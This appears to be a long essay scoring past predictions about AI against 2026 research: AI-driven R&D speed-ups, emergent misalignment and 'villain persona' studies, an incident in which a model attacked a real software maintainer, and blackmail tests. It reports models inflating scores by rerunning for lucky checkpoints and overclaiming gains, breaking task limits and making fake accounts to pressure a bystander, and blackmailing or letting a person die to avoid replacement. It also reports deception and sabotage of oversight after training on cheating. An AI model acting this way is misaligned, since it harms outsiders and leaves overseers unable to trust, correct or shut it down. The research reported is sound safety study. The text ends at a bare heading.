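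Writing code is only part of research, which also requires deciding what is worth trying and noticing when it isn't working. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment on this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch picked a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it to come up with something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

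GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the methods were compared at similar running times. A more generous reading gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 claimed an improvement but achieved none. Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone who used such a model for research would have to check all its work, and would lose some of the time saved.

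Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still could not fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Epoch's comparison was demanding, though, because the human method had worked well enough to publish. Most people given the same budget would presumably have failed too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less restrictive task. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed in character. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. An author of each original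 paper then marked the result as a conference reviewer would.

Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

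The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The sample was only two papers, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with an OpenAI model and different supporting software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

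The weak version of the claim clearly held up, because AI does a large part of the work of building AI. Kevin Warwick had the strong version in mind when he wrote of robots that reprogram themselves without human help. That version had no separate deadline, so it is not yet due, but the models that outsiders tested in 2026 fell well short of it.

### How much faster one laboratory is moving

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusual access to the company's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that, on tasks with a clear measure of success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or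 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

The public part of the case relies on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be explained by Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or by its models being less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

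Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes plain when unreleased models go on the chart. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's process.)

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Readers cannot check it because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

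The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, used these figures to estimate AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. (Two to the power of 0.8, one way of taking 80% of a doubling, is about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in its most aggressive model. The mismatch could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong.

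A small experiment supports the idea that better AI makes researchers faster. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with an obvious measure of success. It also compared two AI models with each other, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

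The other large laboratories have reported less. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three of its new models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The forecasting firm FutureSearch found that Google had reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not reach the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. Anthropic, however, told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment.

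The claim that AI would speed up progress in AI held up. The evidence comes mainly from one company, and the size of the effect is uncertain, but even METR's lowest estimate of the speedup is above 1x.

### The part that doesn't speed up

A doubling may seem modest for a company whose models write most of its code, but much of the gap comes from work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the first part takes 8 days instead of 80 and the second still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the gain could never exceed five times.

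Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share *u* of the work stays unchanged and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job gets done 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*) times as fast.

| Share of work unchanged | Overall gain if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Overall gain if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Highest possible gain |
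|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |

When a fifth of the work is not automated, a tenfold improvement in the AI raises the gain only from 3.6 to 4.8. When only 1% is not automated, the same improvement raises it from 9 to 50. Partial automation is therefore a good reason to expect modest gains for now, but whether they stay modest depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at tracking this, with a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

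The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of whatever has become quick, such as trying out many versions of an idea. How much that helps depends on whether the quick work can replace the slow work. Thomas Kwa of METR has looked at the case where it can't. If everything other than coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

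Computing power is the other constraint. A new training method has to be tested on chips, and an AI that thinks faster doesn't make the chips any faster. Adding more chips requires factories, buildings and electricity. Cotra shows how much this matters by working backwards from METR's doubling.

An AI model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the training method uses that power. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra puts the figure between 2.5 and 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

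Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that with a fixed supply of chips, making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the work, and three times as fast takes nine. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they go faster. She guesses that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and finds it striking that they informally report about twelve.

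That agreement should not count for much. METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used a model, and judged that the results showed little about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Amdahl's law also makes the tenfold figure hard to believe. Researchers' work as a whole can go ten times faster only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up took at most a tenth of their time beforehand. Yet the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not be trusted to choose an approach or to see that it had failed. The mismatch may arise because Anthropic's unreleased models are much better than Opus 4.8. Progress may also depend mostly on tuning things that are easy to measure, which AI does well, though Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how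 much of the progress comes from such tuning. Or METR's estimate may be too high.

### The case for a runaway, and the case against

People who expect runaway AI progress think a feedback loop has already begun, in which better AI helps researchers build still better AI sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also thinks people should have expected the acceleration, since laboratory staff had been saying for some time that progress was about to speed up.

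Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit a speed-up of 1.7, gives February 2027.

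Three sets of authors agreed within a week, but their agreement adds little to what METR found. All three were responding to the same METR report about one company, and none had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Sceptics reply that AI's successes in AI research come from tasks where a program can score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can improve its score on such tasks, but can't learn that way to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise when it should start again. On this view, the work that remains hard to automate includes the most important decisions, and nobody knows how to train AI to make them because nobody has a reliable way to score them. In the same experiment, AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' bad papers, and a reviewer that could tell good research from bad would provide the missing score.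 But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything.

Limits on computing power also support the sceptics' case. If Cotra's assumption about experiments is right, making AI researchers a hundred times faster would speed up discovery only tenfold, even before ideas become harder to find. A panel of leading AI scientists was already sceptical of an intelligence explosion when it met in 2009.

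Forecasts in this area have changed a great deal. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly changed. By November, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Reality may have changed that quickly, but the dates will probably move again.

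The disagreement is about whether each gain in AI's research ability shortens the time to the next one, as in the example where every doubling takes 70% as long as the last. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell, because a single step up to twice the old speed would look much the same so far as the start of an explosion. The sceptics are right about the AI that outsiders could test in 2026. Their case for the years ahead is weaker, because the length of task that AI can handle has doubled about ten times since 2022, and under Amdahl's law large gains can arrive late and quickly.

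The claim that runaway self-improvement would happen within days, in a single machine, cannot be tested yet, because no machine surpasses people at AI research as a whole. But the details already look doubtful. Skynet took 25 days and, as far as the film shows, needed no outside help. Even the forecasters most convinced that a runaway is coming mostly expect it to take months or a year, and they describe it happening in a company with human staff, large numbers of AI agents, and data centres where experiments wait for chips.

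### Vinge's window

Vinge gave two dates, and the verdicts on them differ. His prediction in March 1993 that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would occur "during the next thirty years" did not hold up. When that period ended in March 2023, the best models could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman machines is still open. He was right that they would not arrive before 2005, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, since few scientists in 1993 expected them within twelve years. The 2030 limit looks far more reasonable now than it would have in 2010, and if Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right, the machines will arrive well before it. Good thought people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not.

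Vinge's reasoning was better than his thirty-year date. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and today's AI would be impossible without it. But he did not think fast hardware was enough. He expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and thought machines would wake up only after hardware had gone well beyond the power of the brain. He also described how he might be wrong. If engineers failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines that nobody could improve further.

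## Machines that despise humans

Machines despise humans in both *The Matrix* and Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). In *The Matrix*, a computer program in the form of a government agent tells a captured man that humans are a plague. In Ellison's story, the computer AM keeps the last few people alive so that it can torture them.

Skynet, the example people usually name first, is a different case because it does not need to hate humans to attack them. In the first *Terminator* film, a soldier from the future says the defence computer "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second film, it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. The same is true of HAL in *2001*. It turns on its crew after they discuss shutting it down, which would put the mission at risk.

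### Whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*

Many people who worked on AI risk disliked having their concerns compared to science fiction. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. He said that nobody sensible thought computers would spontaneously acquire a wish to hurt people. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covered AI risk for Vox, said on a podcast in March 2021 that science fiction had damaged the cause. She found ridiculous the idea that robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and start shooting.

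skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted both remarks in 2022 and replied that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone either. It attacks because people might stop it, and specialists feared much the same of real AI. On this view the films and the specialists share two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and its goals may differ from theirs. skluug suspected that the critics were confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*, and that they mainly wanted to avoid sounding crazy. But skluug conceded that the time-travelling assassin is absurd, and that the film shows a roughly fair fight, which a war against a superintelligence would not be.

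Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper on the podcast, took skluug's side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring. He noted that the first two Terminator films explain the war between humans and machines differently. In the first, a machine ordered to deal with threats concludes that everyone is a threat, so the fault lies in the orders its builders gave it. In the second, the machine's operators really are trying to destroy it. He admitted that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun rather than either explanation.

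skluug and Yglesias are right about the plot, and this changes the scoring. *The Terminator* should not go down as a forecast of hatred that failed, because it shows a machine that treats people as obstacles. Piper's complaint survives in a narrower form, since audiences may take something other than the plot from a film, but neither side had evidence of what viewers actually believed.

Several of the non-fiction warnings don't involve hatred either. Collins's network removes people because they might cause it to malfunction, and Moravec's robots outbid them. Warwick's scenario, in which machines farm humans, comes closest to contempt, though farmers don't generally hate their animals.

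### The argument that needs no hatred

Two texts published in 2008 set out the specialists' alternative in detail. Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* draws several conclusions about a system that has a goal, even one as harmless as winning at chess, and picks the actions it expects to serve that goal best.

1. A more capable system would win more games, so the system has a reason to improve itself.
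2. A later version with a different goal would win fewer, so it has a reason to keep its goal from changing.
3. It cannot win anything once someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to stay in operation.
4. More computing power, energy and materials would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them.

Omohundro concluded that a chess robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

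Staying in operation and gaining resources are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other aim. For example, someone who wants to open a hospital and someone who wants to open a casino both need money. In Omohundro's argument, people matter to the machine only because they own things it could use and can switch it off.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky writes that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, and that they do the same with minds nothing like theirs. His example is the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive, but the artist did, and drew the monster as if it would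 too. The idea of a machine that despises humans comes from the same mistake.

Yudkowsky then argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so nobody should expect an AI to have human feelings by default, whether kind or cruel. Its power doesn't determine what it will do either. A superintelligence could bake enormous cheesecakes, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them. Its actions depend on its goals, which its builders can get wrong without noticing. A system that learned to value happiness from pictures of smiling people might fill space with tiny smiling faces. A very powerful system whose goal leaves people out would endanger them even if it didn't hate them, because, in his words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

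The two arguments support each other. Yudkowsky gives a reason why an AI's goals might leave out human welfare, and Omohundro explains why many different goals would bring the AI into conflict with people.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through. This is a good reply to *The Matrix*, but it doesn't answer Omohundro. He argued that a machine's drives would follow from its having a goal at all, and never appealed to instinct.

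A more serious objection is that Omohundro's agent pursues one goal without limit, and real systems may not. A language model asked to draft an email has little reason to acquire a power station. Even when a system has a reason to acquire something, the reason may be weak. It might get what it needs by asking, or its training may have given it stronger reasons to respect people's property. Armstrong and colleagues had a similar reservation about the strong version of Omohundro's thesis. His argument shows how a single-minded agent would tend to behave, but not how single-minded any particular system is.

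Critics also argue that Yudkowsky's space of possible minds has little bearing on the minds people build. Developers train their models on an enormous quantity of human writing rather than choosing minds from that space at random, so the models' concepts and manners are largely human. This objection has held up well, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because a lot of human writing is contemptuous.

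### Chatbots that turned on their users

In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users a Bing search chatbot built on an OpenAI model. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and capped conversations at five exchanges.

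Google's Gemini produced the clearest example in November 2024. A graduate student in Michigan was using it for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it wrote him a message addressed to "you, human". The message called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Google said the reply was nonsensical and broke its policies.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler on the social network X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, for about 16 hours an update had made Grok prone to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update had also restored an instruction not to be afraid of offending people.

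Bing's chatbot was more threatening than contemptuous, and much of what it wrote to Roose was affectionate. Grok's contempt was for Jews, and it came from people. Only Gemini's message, which told a user that humans like him are worthless, closely fits the popular fear. The chatbot took no harmful action afterwards in any of the three cases. The companies have not published how often such things happen, and three notorious conversations out of an immense number are almost no guide to frequency. They do show that commercial systems can voice hostility to people who have not asked for it.

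### From insecure code to enslaving humans

Accidents like these might have no common cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a way to produce hostility on purpose. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained security holes. When they then asked the model about other subjects, its answers included malicious advice and arguments for enslaving humans, although the added training had contained no mention of either. They named the effect "emergent misalignment".

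Other groups soon reproduced the result. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Bad advice produced more misalignment than bad code, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than absurdly wrong advice.

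The best source for misalignment rates in models that anyone can download is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026). They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and matching copies on good advice from the same fields. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another AI model marked the 240 answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned. The matching copies gave at most one such answer in 240.

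The 35% figure does not apply to ordinary requests, such as asking an ordinary assistant for a recipe. Betley and colleagues designed the questions to bring out bad behaviour, and some invite it, such as the one in the wider set that asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. Not every answer marked as misaligned expresses contempt, since dangerous advice counts too. The models were also fairly small. The experiments do show that a little training can turn a polite model into something like a film villain, and that a little more can turn it back. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the change.

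### Borrowed characters

Most researchers attribute the effect to the characters a model learns from its training text. A model first learns to predict human writing, and it must be able to write like a villain to predict what a villain says next. Further training then strengthens one character, the helpful assistant. A helpful assistant would not slip security holes into someone's program without a warning, but a malicious character might. Training on such answers therefore strengthens whatever inside the model produces malicious characters, who also express views on subjects other than code.

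Wang and colleagues looked for this inside GPT-4o, using a tool that splits the model's internal activity into about two million features. They searched for features that grew stronger after the bad training and also caused the bad behaviour. The most powerful one responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When they turned it up in a normal model, the model wrote like a comic-book villain, and when they turned it down in a misaligned model, the misbehaviour was suppressed. Some models that write out their reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

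Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four models. One feature made a model write "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Another made 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, a much higher rate than they had achieved by training. They then ran a million web pages through the models to find which ones activated these features. Many were about villains, domination or coercion, and fan pages about fictional characters were common. The developers have not released their training data, so the web pages are a stand-in for it, and the match does not prove that such pages created the features.

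An experiment at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned more broadly. The wider misalignment disappeared when they first trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad. One would expect this result if the model was inferring what sort of character cheats.

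But the villain is not always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of bad data and then asked it whether it was better described as a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports, it chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, the data used in the original experiment, it never did. Yet when that model was asked each question ten times, 65% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. The villain account could allow for a character who does harm while sincerely claiming to be good, as many in literature do, but it would then be harder to refute.

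Some rival explanations do not involve a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one by Minegishi and colleagues, in which features that often occur together in text end up close together inside the model, so training that strengthens one also strengthens its neighbours. It also reports that Su and colleagues got stronger and more transferable misalignment from data written in the voice of a bad character than from data that was merely wrong, which favours the character account.

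In another awkward result, Vetter and colleagues found that models trained on the villainous web pages themselves, lightly tidied up, became incoherent more often than malicious. Training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model had written from the same pages worked better, producing up to 10% misaligned answers. So reading about villains is apparently not enough to make a model malicious. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the villain is already in the model and the extra training attaches it to the assistant role.

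The character account is probably broadly right. If so, it weakens the usual reassurance that a chatbot's hostile words are only words, because a model that writes a villain's lines in conversation might also take a villain's actions when it works as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw some of this when ordinary safety training made their model behave well in chat but not on tasks where it acted as an agent. Wang and colleagues found that training on cheating at coding increased deception and sabotage of oversight without producing any villainous talk. A model may therefore treat humans better or worse than its words about them suggest.

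### An attack without ill will

The most serious known case of an AI system acting against a particular person in 2026 seems to have involved no hostility. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise with access to the live internet. In its first report, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, with the safeguards of Anthropic's public models turned off.

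In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In its written reasoning, the model described the maintainer as simulated, part of the game. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the episode from just before the attack, with a simulator standing in for the internet. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that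 the internet was real.

The additions did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 in place. Yet with only about four, the model said more often than not, when questioned separately, that attacking was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Adding an explicit section headed "do not attack" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in circumstances where they also said, if asked, that the attack would do real harm. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

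The unchanged attack rate does not by itself distinguish indifference from malice, because a model that attacks every time cannot attack more often when it learns that the victim is human. The model's excuses are better evidence against malice, since a machine that despised people would have no need to persuade itself that its victim was not a person. Mythos 5 kept finding bad reasons to conclude that the maintainer was not real. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue.

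They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish. Anthropic had reached a similar view of an earlier model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model's misbehaviour came from attempts to do what the user had asked "by unwanted means", not from a hidden goal.

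To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises with similar temptations. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied widely.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
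| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. This seems to be an improvement, but those later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so nobody can say how much of it would survive outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also doubtful, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

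This behaviour is close to what the specialists described in 2008, with some differences. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the real danger is an AI that does exactly what people ask, like a genie in a fairy tale. Mythos 5 pursued its assigned task but broke the limits that came with it, so it was hardly obedient. It also differed from the coldly rational agent in Omohundro's paper, because it talked itself into the convenient conclusion, as people often do.

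An AI can also use hostility to achieve a goal. Anthropic describes an autonomous AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When the human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Readers would have seen contempt in the article, but by Anthropic's account the agent wrote it to get him to accept the code.

### Contempt as a motive and as an output

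The claim that machines that surpass people will despise them is **not yet due**, because no machine yet surpasses people across the board. The same is true of the claims about slaves and pets. A weaker version, that AI systems already harm people because they despise them, **did not hold up**. When investigators have looked for a motive, they have found that the system was trying to finish a task. This judgement covers today's systems, and the character account gives some reason to keep checking it.

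The original fear included the idea that machines would give people no thought at all, and this **held up in part**. In the replays of the AISI incident, models' reasoning considered possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. This thoughtlessness appeared in a narrow setting, among systems that people could still stop, and newer models did better.

The fear that machines would express contempt for humans also **held up in part**. Gemini's message appeared in ordinary use, and experimenters can now produce similar statements almost at will. But people feared contempt from machines superior to them, and the machines that expressed it were much less capable than people. These machines did so rarely, after odd conversations, bad instructions or bad training.

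Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen this second kind. People already knew that a program could sound hostile without feeling anything. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had written PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient and responded angrily to its interviewers, but Colby put the anger in deliberately. In the 2020s, developers who wanted a polite assistant got an abusive one by accident, because it had learned from people. Warwick, Joy, Collins, Vinge and Omohundro predicted nothing of the kind in their best-known warnings. Yudkowsky's chapter, if anything, pointed readers away from it. He was right that a machine would not develop contempt for humans just by being intelligent, but he did not anticipate that companies would build their machines from human writing, which contains such contempt.

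Film-makers were right about how such machines would sound, since the speech in *The Matrix* would pass for the output of one of Betley's models. But they deserve little credit for foresight. They made their machines contemptuous because that made them good villains, and had no idea that a machine might learn contempt by imitating villains.

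## Machines that resist being switched off

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, two astronauts hide in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, the ship's computer, which seems to have made a mistake. HAL reads their lips. It kills one of them, cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back into the ship, telling him that the mission matters too much for HAL to let him put it at risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and starts removing HAL's memory, and HAL tells him it is afraid.

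HAL's two lines give different reasons why a machine might resist being switched off. It might fear death, wanting to go on existing for its own sake, or it might need to stay on to finish a task, which makes staying in operation an instrumental goal. Popular stories rarely separate these reasons. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and either reason would fit. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, chorrocks traces the resisting machine back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and notes a variation in the film *Colossus* (1970). Its defence computer merges with its Soviet counterpart and appoints itself guardian of humanity, so it is resisting constraint rather than trying to survive.

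A machine might resist being switched off to protect its task or because it fears death. The behaviour looks the same, but the two reasons lead to different predictions. A machine protecting its task should stop resisting when the task is finished, when its instructions make clear that shutting down comes first, or when a successor will carry on the work, while one that fears death should resist in all three cases.

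### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic published the best-known test of this fear in June 2025. It was a test of what Anthropic called "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful actions that a model chooses for itself while working as an agent. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. The researchers took 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, and told each one that a company, in fact fictional, had bought it to handle email without supervision. The model could read the company's email archive and send messages, and in many versions it also had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

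The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to wipe the model at five o'clock and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind.

Five leading models, each from a different company, tried to blackmail Kyle in 79% to 96% of runs. Claude Opus 4 had one of the highest rates, at 96%. One Claude message told him that if he cancelled the wipe, "this information remains confidential".

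The researchers also separated the two pressures on the model: the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans.

The researchers tested whether models would leak secrets when they faced a goal conflict but no threat of replacement. In the scenario, the company had changed direction, and a competitor sympathetic to the model's goal asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that refusing would not lead to the model's replacement. All 16 models leaked the plans in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked them in 99% or 100%.

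In the version with a threat but no goal conflict, the model learned that a better system with the same goals would replace it. Salib reports high rates of misconduct in this version too. When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in one of a hundred samples.

The version with a threat and no goal conflict comes closest to testing for a fear of death, since a model acting only to complete its task should have welcomed a better successor. Claude Opus 4 still argued from its task, writing that Kyle's assurance about the successor's goals "cannot be verified" and that after a wipe it would "lose all ability to advance my mandate". GPT-4.5 instead wrote of an "imminent threat of termination to my existence". Both of HAL's reasons therefore appear in the models' written reasoning, although Salib concedes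 that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

In the most extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic acknowledged that models might have recognised the test, which seems especially likely here.

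### Tests with nothing dramatic in them

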